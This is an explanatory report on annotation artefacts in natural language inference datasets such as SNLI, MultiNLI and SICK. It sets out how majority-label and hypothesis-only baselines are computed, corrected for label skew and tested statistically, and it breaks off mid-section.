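# Majority-label baselines for detecting annotation artefacts in natural language inference, and when they are weak

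## The inference task and how its data acquire artefacts

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment, is a task in which a system judges how the truth of one text, the hypothesis, depends on another, the premise, which it takes as given. Most datasets use three labels. *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014), the report on a competition for language systems, defines them as entailment when the hypothesis cannot be false if the premise is true, contradiction when the hypothesis is false whenever the premise is true, and neutral when the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true.

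The standard for labels is what a sensible reader would conclude, which is looser than logical proof, and some labels rest on convention. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, give the example of two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific Ocean and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they are about the same boat, but the item is neutral if they may be about different boats. To settle such cases, Bowman and colleagues had both sentences of every item describe a single photograph, so that a reader can assume that "the dog" in one is the dog in the other.

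Researchers use NLI to test language understanding because a system that always chose the right label would have to handle many aspects of language, including word meaning, quantity, tense and belief (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*). But a high score is evidence of this ability only if there is no easier way to predict the label. If contradictory hypotheses in a dataset usually contain the word "not", for example, a system could find many contradictions without looking at the premise. An annotation artefact is a regularity of this kind, which comes from the way people made the data and predicts the label without the intended inference.

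### How workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues released in 2015, holds 570,152 items. Nearly all the premises are literal photograph captions from the Flickr30k collection. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. These became the hypotheses of three items, one for each label.

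The instructions included a worked example about two dogs in a field. The table shows this example beside items from the finished corpus that Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) picked out in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* as typical of what workers produced.

| Label | "Two dogs are running through a field." (premise of the example in the instructions) | "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." (premise of the items in the corpus) |
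|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | There are at least three people on a loading dock. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. |

Each premise yields one hypothesis per label, so the labels are almost equal in number. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, counted 183,416 entailments, 182,764 neutral items and 183,187 contradictions in the SNLI training data. The test data are slightly less even, at 34.3%, 32.8% and 33.0%, probably because of the checking that followed. For about a tenth of the corpus, including all the test items, four more people labelled each item, and the final label was the one that at least three of the five judges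 chose. The final label differed from the original writer's in 6.8% of the checked items. Another 2.0% had no majority, and Bowman and colleagues left these out of their experiments.

Williams and colleagues built the 433,000-item Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI) because they thought photo captions were too narrow a sample of English. Its premises come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction. The collection method stayed the same. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect, following instructions with examples suited to the genre. The raw corpus therefore also has equal numbers of each label.

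When the three labels are equally common, a system that always gives the same answer is right on only about a third of the items. But balancing the labels does not restrict what the hypotheses under each label look like.

### The words and lengths that go with each label

Workers who must write three sentences for each caption, one caption after another, tend to find a routine. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the artefacts come from rules of thumb that workers adopted to write quickly. The hypotheses for the caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks show three such rules. The entailed hypothesis leaves out the people's sexes and counts one woman and two men as "at least three people". The neutral one adds a purpose that the premise doesn't state, and the contradiction adds "not".

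To see how far such habits run through the whole corpus, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training data:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(word, class) = \log \frac{p(word, class)}{p(word, \cdot)\; p(\cdot, class)}$$

The numerator is the probability of finding the word and the label together. The denominator is the word's overall frequency times the label's, which is the probability of finding them together if they were independent. A PMI of zero means that the word carries no information about the label, and a positive value means that the two occur together more often than chance predicts. PMI equals the logarithm of the ratio p(class | word) / p(class), so it corrects for labels that are common overall. In a dataset where 57% of items are neutral, a word whose items are 60% neutral has a PMI close to zero. In SNLI, the same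 60% would be nearly double the expected share.

A word that occurs only twice, both times in contradictions, gets the highest possible PMI for that label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts before computing the probabilities. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) reports word counts for about a quarter of SNLI that illustrate the effect. In that sample, "sleeping" occurs in 1,747 hypotheses, 84% of them contradictions, and "least" occurs in 78, 92% of them entailments. Without smoothing, "least" has the higher PMI, about 1.02 against 0.92 in natural logarithms. Adding 100 to the count for each label lowers "sleeping" only to about 0.83 but "least" to 0.31. With smoothing, a word must be reasonably common as well as concentrated in one label to rank high. On the full training set, where the counts are larger, "least" is still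 in the top five for entailment.

The words that come out on top fit the idea of a few routines:

- **Entailment** goes with general nouns and vague quantities. "Animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" replace the dog, the guitar and the beach of the premise, and "some" or "at least" replaces an exact number.
- **Neutral** goes with modifiers such as "tall", "sad" and "popular" and with superlatives such as "first" and "favorite". These add a detail that is plausible but unconfirmed. Clauses of cause and purpose do the same work, which is why "because" is a strong sign of a neutral item in MultiNLI.
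- **Contradiction** goes with negation: "nobody", "no", "never", "nothing". In SNLI it also goes with "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photograph, and with "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

Two-word sequences can predict the label even better than single words. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" in the data it analyses is a contradiction, and that phrases about intentions, such as "going to" and "waiting for", are strongly associated with the neutral label.

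Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), whereas 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. Adding a purpose makes a neutral hypothesis longer, and many workers seem to have written entailed ones by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found the same tendency in MultiNLI, but it was weaker, which they think may be due to the variety of genres.

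Even the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI each occur in at most 3.2% of the contradictory hypotheses, so a classifier gets its advantage by combining many small cues. Containing such a cue doesn't make an item wrong. For example, "There are animals outdoors" does follow from the caption about the field. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the problem to the distribution of the items, which contains too many entailments of one sort and too many contradictions of another.

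The worked example may explain part of that distribution. Its entailed hypothesis contains "animals" and "outdoors" and drops the number of dogs, and its neutral hypothesis adds the purpose "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the example probably primed the workers. The match alone is weak evidence, since the workers may have had the same obvious ideas as the people who wrote the instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence, although from other tasks, mostly question answering. For each of 14 datasets, they identified the most common word pattern in the examples given to workers. On average, 73% of the examples and about 60% of the items that workers then wrote contained that pattern. For two of the datasets, they also checked items that workers had written without seeing any examples, and the pattern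 was much rarer in those.

Language models given the same task leave similar traces. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions, almost unchanged, to three 2023 models: GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Like the workers, the models used general words such as "person" and "activity" in entailed hypotheses, mentioned intentions and feelings in neutral ones, and used "no" and "not" in contradictions. Some patterns were stronger than in the workers' hypotheses. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the roughly 134,000 training hypotheses from GPT-4. Of Mistral's hypotheses containing a capitalised "There", the first word of the entailed hypothesis about the dogs, 99% are entailments. Models do not rush to earn more per hour, so haste cannot be the whole explanation. Asking for a sentence that fits a given label seems to be enough to produce much of the pattern.

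### Data built by rule and data converted from other tasks

If artefacts arise because people write sentences to fit a given label, a dataset built without that step should have fewer of them. The SICK dataset (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), which Marelli and colleagues built for the 2014 competition, is a useful comparison because it also consists largely of descriptions of photographs. They started from 1,500 pairs of photo and video descriptions, simplified the sentences and then changed them by fixed rules. For example, they turned "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" into a sentence with similar meaning (hunting for food), a negated one (not hunting for fish) and one with much the same words in other roles (a fish hunting for a turtle). They paired the resulting sentences in many combinations, giving about 10,000 items. Ten people then judged each item, and the majority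 judgement became its label.

SICK had no quota for each label, so its labels are unbalanced. Tsuchiya counted 56.7% neutral items, 28.7% entailments and 14.6% contradictions in the test data. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses did no better on SICK than always answering "neutral", but on SNLI it did far better than any constant answer. Tsuchiya suggests that the way the sentences were produced may explain the difference. That is plausible, but SICK also has only 4,500 training items, less than a hundredth of SNLI's number, so a classifier has much less data from which to learn weak cues.

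SICK still has artefacts. One team in the competition found that checking for negative words detected 86.4% of the contradictions, because the rule for making a contrasting sentence so often inserted a "not". The share of sentence pairs with negative words that are contradictions can be much lower. Marelli and colleagues called the trick brittle and noted that it would have failed if they had also put negation into some of the sentences with rearranged words.

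A third way to get NLI data is to convert a dataset made for another purpose. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) examined three such conversions, each with two labels, entailed and not entailed. One comes from a test of pronoun understanding. The premise might be "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis replaces "they" with either "dogs" or "people". Both versions are ordinary sentences, and Poliak and colleagues found few words that occurred mostly with one label.

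The other two conversions left clearer artefacts. In FN+, a paraphrase dataset, the hypothesis repeats the premise with one word replaced. A bad replacement often makes the hypothesis ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations", so bad grammar became a sign that the hypothesis was not entailed. Poliak and colleagues read samples of the hypotheses that a classifier had labelled correctly without seeing the premise. Of the 50 entailed hypotheses, 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the 50 that were not entailed.

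The hypotheses in the remaining dataset, SPR, describe the participants in an event, as in "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Anyone can judge these without a premise, because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this kind of cue from bad grammar or a stray "nobody" because it is a fact about the world. A system can still use it to label the hypothesis without the premise, and a score alone does not show which kind of cue the system used.

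### Three questions that need different tests

Label skew can be measured by counting labels, usually with the majority-label baseline, which gives every item the most frequent label in the training data. This baseline scores about a third on SNLI and 56.7% on SICK. Because it ignores an item's wording, its score cannot reveal artefacts. SNLI, for example, has strong artefacts even though its labels are almost perfectly even.

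Testing a dataset for artefacts requires a predictor that relies on a part of the input that should not be sufficient by itself. The standard choice is the hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier trained and tested on hypotheses with the premises removed. Lists of high-PMI words help explain what such a classifier has learned, but they do not show how many items it can get right.

A model may not use a cue that is present in its data. In MultiNLI, 39% of the items with a comparative or superlative are neutral, slightly more than one would expect. Yet Williams and colleagues found that the three neural models they trained did worse on those items than on the rest, and concluded that the models were not using the cue. By contrast, 48% of the items that contain negation are contradictions, and all three models scored two or three points above their own averages on them. The models may have learned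 to answer "contradiction" in response to negative words, but negated items may also be easier for other reasons. Accuracy on the original items cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, someone has to alter the cue or remove the premise and see whether the model's answers change.

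## Computing the majority-label baseline and reading a score against it

To compute the majority-label baseline, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Count the labels in the training data.
2. Pick the most frequent one.
3. Give that label to every test item and score the result with the same metric as the models.

Tsuchiya writes the rule as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(y)$$

where P(y) is the share of items with label y.

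In SICK, for example, 2,536 of the 4,500 training items are neutral, so the baseline always answers "neutral". By Tsuchiya's count, this is correct for 2,793 of the 4,927 test items, which gives the score of 56.7%. Other work gives 56.87%, which matches the slightly different counts that Marelli and colleagues published (2,790 of 4,906).

Marelli and colleagues also tried guessing at random in proportion to the training labels. This scored 41.8%, because guesses of "entailment" and "contradiction" are right 29% and 15% of the time, while a guess of the majority label is right 57% of the time. If the training and test data have the same label frequencies, no other predictor that uses only those frequencies has a higher expected accuracy than always guessing the majority label. One of the 18 systems ranked in the 2014 competition failed to beat this baseline, scoring 48.7%, eight points below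 it.

The procedure is the same in other fields. *ProtModernBERT* (2026), a paper on protein sequence models, uses it to check that the models' gains do not come merely from skewed labels.

### Why the label must come from the training data

Picking the most common label in the test set uses the test answers, which the models are not allowed to see. It also guarantees that the baseline is at least at chance level, which is one divided by the number of labels. A label picked from the training data can score below chance. Poliak and colleagues report a baseline of 49.95% on DPR, a two-label dataset built from pronoun questions, so the more common label in the training data was very slightly less common in the test data.

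This happens easily when a dataset is nearly balanced. If the test portion takes more than its share of one label, the other label becomes the majority in the training data. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) gives an example from a task about which adjectives are typical of which nouns. The labels are close to evenly split, and the experimenters tested on five portions in turn, training on the rest each time. Predicting the training majority label was right only 47.3% of the time on average.

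In MultiNLI the choice of label is almost arbitrary. Potts (2020), in a notebook for a Stanford course, counts 130,903 contradictions, 130,900 neutral items and 130,899 entailments in the training data. Under the strict rule, the constant answer is therefore "contradiction", by three items. However, Williams and colleagues say entailment is the most frequent class, at about 35% of the development items (those used to check models before the final test). They report baselines of 36.5% for test items from the genres used in training and 35.6% for the other genres. They probably used the most common label in the evaluation data. The difference can only be a few points, but it can matter when comparing a weak model with the baseline.

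Bigger differences arise when the splits have different label frequencies. *Most babies are little and most problems are huge* (Pavlick and Callison-Burch, 2016) presents ADD-1, a dataset for testing whether a sentence still follows after someone inserts one adjective. For example, a reader can probably infer from "Her laugh was rather derisive" that her laugh was bitter. Always answering "not entailed" scores 75.10% on the development data and 85.27% on the test data.

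The likely reason is that Pavlick and Callison-Burch treated unclear cases differently in the test data. Annotators rated each item from 1 (definite contradiction) to 5 (definite entailment). In the training and development data, an average of 3.5 or more counted as entailment and anything lower as non-entailment. For the test data, they kept only items with an average of at most 3 or at least 4. The unclear items must have included a larger share of entailments than the clear ones, so removing them made "non-entailment" a better guess. A model that scored 80% on both splits would be five points above the baseline on the first but five points below it on the test data.

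Marelli and colleagues avoided this problem in SICK by splitting the data so that each label was equally represented in both halves. Without such a split, the baseline can score very low. In *Extracting actionable information from microtexts* (2020), always predicting the most common label from one collection of tweets gave an F1 score (explained below) of only 0.05 on another. Assigning every possible label to every tweet, which the task allowed, scored 0.48, and the paper used that as its baseline instead.

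### How much of a high score the constant answer explains

Because baselines differ so much, raw accuracies from different datasets are hard to compare. In 2018, the best published accuracy was 92.2% on ADD-1 and 89.3% on SNLI, which makes ADD-1 look slightly closer to solved. But a constant answer already scores 85.27% on ADD-1 and only 34.28% on SNLI. A simple correction is to divide the gain over the baseline by the largest possible gain:

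$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{100 - \text{majority}}$$

The result is 0 for the constant answer, 1 for a perfect system and negative for anything worse than the constant answer. It can also be read as the share of the constant answer's errors that a system avoids. On ADD-1, the constant answer is wrong on 57 of the 387 test items, and a predictor with 92.2% accuracy is wrong on 30. The predictor avoids 27 of the 57 errors, so its corrected score is 27/57, or 0.47.

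The table applies the correction to test results that Poliak and colleagues collected in 2018. Two of its datasets are new to this report. MPE uses four captions of the same photograph as the premise, and SciTail pairs statements made from school science questions with sentences from other texts.

| Dataset | Number of labels | Constant answer (%) | Best result listed in 2018 (%) | Corrected score |
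|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADD-1 | 2 | 85.27 | 92.2 | 0.47 |
| SNLI | 3 | 34.28 | 89.3 | 0.84 |
| SICK | 3 | 56.87 | 84.6 | 0.64 |
| SPR | 2 | 65.44 | 80.6 | 0.44 |
| FN+ | 2 | 57.48 | 80.5 | 0.54 |
| SciTail | 2 | 60.04 | 77.3 | 0.43 |
| MPE | 3 | 42.40 | 56.3 | 0.24 |
| DPR | 2 | 49.95 | 49.5 | −0.01 |

The correction moves ADD-1 from first place to fourth, behind SNLI, SICK and FN+. On DPR, the best system did no better than always giving the majority label, so its accuracy of nearly 50% is no evidence that it learned anything about pronouns.

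These figures are historical, and some were already out of date or misleading in 2018. The 56.3% on MPE is the best result for a model trained on MPE alone. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier, 2017), which introduced the dataset, also reports 64.0% for a model trained first on SNLI, a corrected score of 0.38. *Multi-turn Inference Matching Network for Natural Language Inference* (2019) reports 66.0%, a corrected score of 0.41.

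The paper on MPE also compares a more elaborate baseline with a constant answer. Lai and colleagues tested whether the task reduces to judging each of the four captions separately. They collected human labels for each caption paired with the hypothesis and combined them by simple rules. Taking the majority of the four labels gave the right answer for only 34.6% of the development items. A better rule, which compared the number of entailments with the number of contradictions, reached 41.7%. Always answering "contradiction" is right on 40.2% of the same items, so even with correct labels for each caption, the better rule gained only 1.5 percentage points over a constant answer.

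The 92.2% on ADD-1 comes from another baseline, which looks up the inserted adjective and gives that adjective's most frequent label in the training data. Like the constant answer, this is a label-prior baseline, meaning it uses only label frequencies, but it computes them separately for each value of one feature, here the adjective. The best trained system that Pavlick and Callison-Burch tested, a recurrent neural network, scored 87.3%, only two points above the constant answer, for a corrected score of 0.14. They concluded that the systems had failed even to learn which label usually goes with each adjective.

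Unlike the constant answer, the adjective lookup bases its prediction on part of the input, so its seven-point advantage shows that one word of the hypothesis carries information about the label. That information need not be an artefact, though. Inserting "brown" usually adds a new claim and inserting "possible" usually doesn't, because of what the adjectives mean.

A low corrected score can also reflect a limit on how well anyone could do. Human annotators reached 93.3% on ADD-1, which is only 0.55 after correction, so 0.47 is high by comparison. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* later got 91.2% from a version of BERT, a pretrained language model, that focused on the noun and the adjective. That model's corrected score is 0.40, much better than the recurrent network's but below the adjective lookup's.

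### The baseline depends on the metric

Accuracy counts every item equally, so a system can do well on a skewed dataset while failing completely on the rarer labels. Many papers therefore report macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of the system's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of items with that label that the system identifies. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the average F1 over all labels.

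A constant answer has an F1 of zero for every label that it never gives. For the label that it does give, recall is 1 and precision equals p, the share of test items with that label. With k labels, this gives

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Always answering "neutral" on SICK gives an F1 of 0.72 for neutral and zero for the other two labels. The macro-F1 is therefore about 0.24, while the accuracy is 56.7%. On balanced data, always giving the same label yields a macro-F1 of 0.33 with two labels and 0.17 with three.

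A model can be below the baseline on one metric and above it on another. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested systems that judge whether evidence supports or contradicts a scientific claim. Of its items, 50.4% are labelled "Not Enough Evidence", 42.2% "Support" and 7.5% "Contradict". Always answering "Not Enough Evidence" scores 50.4% in accuracy and 0.22 in macro-F1. An NLI model in the study scored 37.4% and 0.32. It predicted "Contradict" too often and "Not Enough Evidence" too rarely, which greatly lowered its accuracy, but it still got some items right for each label, which raised its macro-F1. The two best systems also ranked differently on the two metrics. Llama 3.1 8B was slightly ahead of Qwen3 8B in accuracy (81.1% against 80.8%) but well behind in macro-F1 (0.72 against 0.79).

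Comparing a score in one metric with a baseline in another can lead to a wrong conclusion. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% for models that saw only the hypotheses. It compares them with a random baseline of 33.3% and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. If the labels are balanced and the scores are macro-averaged, random guessing would score 33.3% in F1, but always giving the same label would score only 16.7%. A model that mostly repeats one label can therefore score below 33.3% in F1 even if its accuracy is above chance, so the F1 scores alone do not show whether the hypotheses contain usable cues.

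The baseline also depends on how F1 is averaged. *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* (2024) gives the macro-F1 of a constant answer on balanced two-label data as 0.67. That is the F1 of the label always given, and averaging it with the zero for the other label gives 0.33. Some researchers deliberately report F1 for only one label, usually the rarer one, and the constant answer that maximises it may differ from the one that maximises accuracy. On ADD-1, one version of BERT failed in training and answered "entailment" for every item. Its accuracy was 14.7%, but its F1 for entailment was 0.26, whereas the F1 from always answering "not entailed" would be 0 because that answer finds no entailments. In the task about typical adjectives, always answering "typical" had an accuracy of 50.7% but an F1 of 0.67, higher than that of any trained model.

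### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so its label frequencies differ somewhat from those of the larger population of items it is meant to represent. If n items are drawn at random and a share p of the population has the chosen label, the standard error of the constant answer's accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 1,000 items and three equally common labels, the standard error of a constant answer's accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points. In roughly 95% of such samples, the constant answer would score between 30.4% and 36.3%. A model that guesses at random has the same range, so a score of 35% on a test set of this size is not evidence that a model has learned anything.

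The formula also helps to judge differences between splits. On MPE, the constant answer scores 40.2% on the 1,000 development items and 42.4% on the 1,000 test items. The standard error of that difference is about 2.2 points, so chance can easily explain it. The gap on ADD-1 is ten points, with a standard error of about 2.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. That gap is consistent with the removal of unclear items.

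Accuracy estimates from small test sets are imprecise. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) examines a set of 253 items from Japanese companies' communications with investors. Always choosing the majority label scores 54.9%. For a model with 56% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49.8% to 62.0%, which includes the baseline.

Correcting for the baseline magnifies these errors when the baseline is high. One percentage point of accuracy changes the corrected score by 0.015 on SNLI but by 0.068 on ADD-1. ADD-1 has only 387 test items, so its corrected score of 0.47 has a standard error of about 0.09, even if the baseline is treated as exact.

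A model and a constant answer are scored on the same items, so comparing them item by item is more sensitive than comparing separate intervals for their scores. Tsuchiya used a sign test, which considers only the items that exactly one of the two predictors gets right. On SICK, the hypothesis-only classifier gave an answer other than "neutral" for just 8 of the 4,927 test items. It was right on three of them, the constant answer was right on three others, and both were wrong on the remaining two. This even split is no evidence of a difference (p = 0.65).

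### Balanced labels keep the baseline near a third

Even extreme artefacts would leave the majority-label baseline on SNLI unchanged. Suppose someone added "nobody" to every contradiction and "because" to every neutral item, and removed both words everywhere else. A rule that looked for these two words would label every item correctly, but always guessing the majority label would still score 34.28%, because the labels would not have changed.

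For the same reason, the corrected score of 0.84 on SNLI cannot show how the system reached its answers. After the correction, a right answer still counts the same whether the system noticed the word "nobody" or compared the hypothesis with the premise, and a classifier that never saw the premises scored 69% on the same test set. Beating the majority-label baseline on balanced data shows that a system has found something useful in the input, but not whether it is an artefact. This also applies to balanced test sets that people wrote to defeat a particular model.

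## Predicting the label from the hypothesis alone

Three 2018 papers, by Poliak and colleagues, Gururangan and colleagues, and Tsuchiya, introduced the hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that is given the hypothesis without the premise. On SNLI, their classifiers labelled 63% to 69% of the test items correctly, compared with about 34% for always predicting the most common label.

### The majority label within each group

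The baseline applies the majority-label rule within groups of similar hypotheses instead of once to the whole dataset. Suppose a balanced dataset has 300 items, and 60 of the hypotheses contain a negation:

| Hypotheses | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a negation | 6 | 6 | 48 | 60 |
| Without a negation | 94 | 94 | 52 | 240 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

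Giving every item the same label is right on 100 of the 300 items, or 33.3%. Choosing one label for the hypotheses with a negation and another for the rest does better. "Contradiction" is right for 48 of the hypotheses with a negation. For the rest, "entailment" and "neutral" are equally good, and each is right 94 times. The total is 142 of 300, or 47.3%.

A finer division, for instance by negation and length together, could raise the score further. In the limit, every possible hypothesis h is a group of its own, and the best accuracy that any hypothesis-only classifier can reach is

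$$\sum_h P(h)\,\max_y P(y \mid h)$$

P(h) is the frequency of the hypothesis, and P(y | h) is the share of its occurrences that have label y. The formula therefore averages the share of each hypothesis's most common label, weighted by the hypothesis's frequency. For the two groups in the table, it gives 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.392 = 0.473, as before.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a modified version of SNLI that contains three copies of every item, each with a different label. Each hypothesis therefore occurs equally often with all three labels, so the ceiling on hypothesis-only accuracy is exactly one third, the lowest possible.

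Dividing a group never lowers the ceiling, but raises it only if the new groups have different majority labels. Suppose that 180 of the 300 items were neutral and 60 were contradictions, and that the 60 hypotheses with a negation included 30 neutral items, 24 contradictions and 6 entailments. A hypothesis with a negation would be a contradiction 40% of the time, and one without a negation only 15% of the time. But "neutral" would still be the best answer in both groups, so accuracy would stay at the 60% that a constant answer achieves. On skewed data, a hypothesis-only classifier can therefore fail to beat the majority-label baseline even though the hypotheses carry information about the label.

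The ceiling is hard to calculate from real data. If every hypothesis in a sample is different, each group has one item and one label, and the formula gives 100%. A lookup table would reach that score on the sample but be useless for new hypotheses. Researchers therefore train a classifier on one part of the data and test it on another. Apart from sampling error, the classifier's test accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. The gap between them depends on the kind of classifier and the amount of training data.

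### From single words to pretrained encoders

The simplest method is to count single words. For a word w and a label l, Poliak and colleagues compute

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{count(w, l)}{count(w)}$$

and call words with a high value for some label "give-aways". A single give-away achieves little. In the quarter of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak analysed, 592 of about 134,000 training hypotheses contain "Nobody", and 93% of these are contradictions. Answering "contradiction" for them and "entailment" for all the others gains only about 0.4 percentage points over always answering "entailment". The more common word "sleeping" gains about one point.

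Naive Bayes, which Tsuchiya used, combines the evidence from all the words in a hypothesis:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(y) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid y)$$

P(x_i | y) is the frequency of the word x_i in hypotheses with label y, and the formula treats the words as independent once the label is known. Suppose negation occurs in 48% of contradictions and 6% of neutral items, and "because" in 5% of contradictions and 30% of neutral items. If the labels are balanced, a hypothesis with both gets a score of 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.024 for contradiction and 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.018 for neutral, so contradiction scores higher. Without any words, only P(y) is left, and the formula is the majority-label rule.

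Combinations of words can reveal more about the label than single words. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that also counts pairs of adjacent words. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) extracted patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed between them. In SNLI, 78.8% of the hypotheses that contain "outdoors" are entailments. The share rises to 95.9% for hypotheses that have "A", then any two words, then "outdoors" at the end.

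Neural networks can learn such combinations without a list of patterns. Poliak and colleagues took InferSent, a competitive NLI model of the time, and removed the part that handles the premise. The remaining recurrent network reads the hypothesis in both directions and turns it into a single vector, from which a small classifier predicts the label. Pretrained encoders such as BERT and T5 have the added advantage of having already learned a great deal about English from other text. Proebsting and Poliak trained BERT on hypotheses alone, and Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, did the same with T5-XXL, a much larger model.

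The table lists the resulting accuracies. Where MultiNLI has two figures, the first is for the genres in the training data and the second for other genres.

| Learner | SNLI (%) | MultiNLI (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | 34.3 | 35.4 / 35.2 | Gururangan and colleagues |
| Neural classifier, selected single words | 60.2 | 49.8 / 49.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| Naive Bayes, single words | 63.3 | – | Tsuchiya |
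| Neural classifier, selected word patterns | 64.4 | 52.9 / 52.9 | Liu and colleagues |
| fastText | 67.0 | 53.9 / 52.3 | Gururangan and colleagues |
| Recurrent network | 69.0 | 55.5 / 55.2 | Poliak and colleagues |
| T5-XXL | 70.9 | 64.2 | Havaldar and colleagues |
| BERT | 72 | – | Proebsting and Poliak |

The test items are not the same in every row, so differences of a point or two mean little. On SNLI, Naive Bayes achieves about three quarters of BERT's gain over the constant answer, which suggests that most of the usable cues are single words. The choice of learner matters more on MultiNLI, where fastText gains 17 to 19 points over the constant answer and T5-XXL gains about 29.

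A stronger learner makes the hypothesis-only baseline a stricter test of a dataset. If a learner beats the majority-label baseline by more than chance would explain, the hypotheses contain usable cues. A learner that scores close to the majority-label baseline may have missed cues that a better one would find. Anyone arguing that a dataset has few artefacts should therefore use the strongest learner available and train it on plenty of data.

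Pretraining does not guarantee a strong result. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* reports that ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained model, scores 61.6% on SNLI from the hypotheses alone. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, also uses ELECTRA-small and gives two figures, 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the results table. All three scores are below that of Naive Bayes, a much simpler method. SNLI's cues are the same in each case, so the shortfall must come from the model or its training.

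A hypothesis-only score is a poor threshold for separating models that use cues from models that understand, because the score depends on which learner produces it. The paper with the 61.6% figure argues that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious cues. With BERT as the hypothesis-only learner, the upper limit would have been about ten points higher.

### Testing the gain with a sign test

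A gain of 29 points on almost 10,000 items can hardly be chance, but smaller gains need a test. Tsuchiya applied the sign test to SNLI as well as SICK, again comparing Naive Bayes with the constant answer. The counts for SNLI, where the constant answer is "entailment", follow from the paper's table of predicted and correct labels:

| | Naive Bayes right | Naive Bayes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer right | 2,275 | 1,093 |
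| Constant answer wrong | 3,944 | 2,512 |

The sign test uses only the 5,037 items on which exactly one of the two is right. Under the null hypothesis, each is equally likely to be the one that is right, so Naive Bayes should be right on about 2,519 of these items, but it is right on 3,944. The test rejects the null hypothesis, under which a result this lopsided has a probability of less than 10⁻²⁰⁰.

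Tsuchiya reverses the usual convention, in which the null hypothesis is that there is no difference between the two predictors and a significant result rejects it. The paper's null hypothesis is that the label "is determinable without the premise sentence", and a significant difference means that it is *not* rejected. "Determinable" is also too strong for SNLI, since Naive Bayes is wrong on more than a third of the items.

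The wording matters for SICK, where the test found no significant difference. In Tsuchiya's terms, this result rejects the idea that the hypotheses reveal the labels, but in the usual terms it is not evidence that SICK has no artefacts.

The p-value also doesn't show how large a gain is. The same counts give a difference of 29.0 percentage points on SNLI, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27.7 to 30.3. That interval is more useful than the p-value for comparing datasets.

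### Measuring the gain in bits

Accuracy depends only on which label a classifier ranks first. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) instead uses a measure based on the probability that a model assigns to the correct label. The penalty for an item is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, which is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for one half, and 1.58 bits for one third.

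To apply the measure to hypotheses, a researcher trains two copies of the same model. The first receives the hypotheses, while the second receives an empty string for every item. The second copy can learn nothing except how common each label is, so it is a label-prior baseline. The usable information is the difference between their average penalties on new items:

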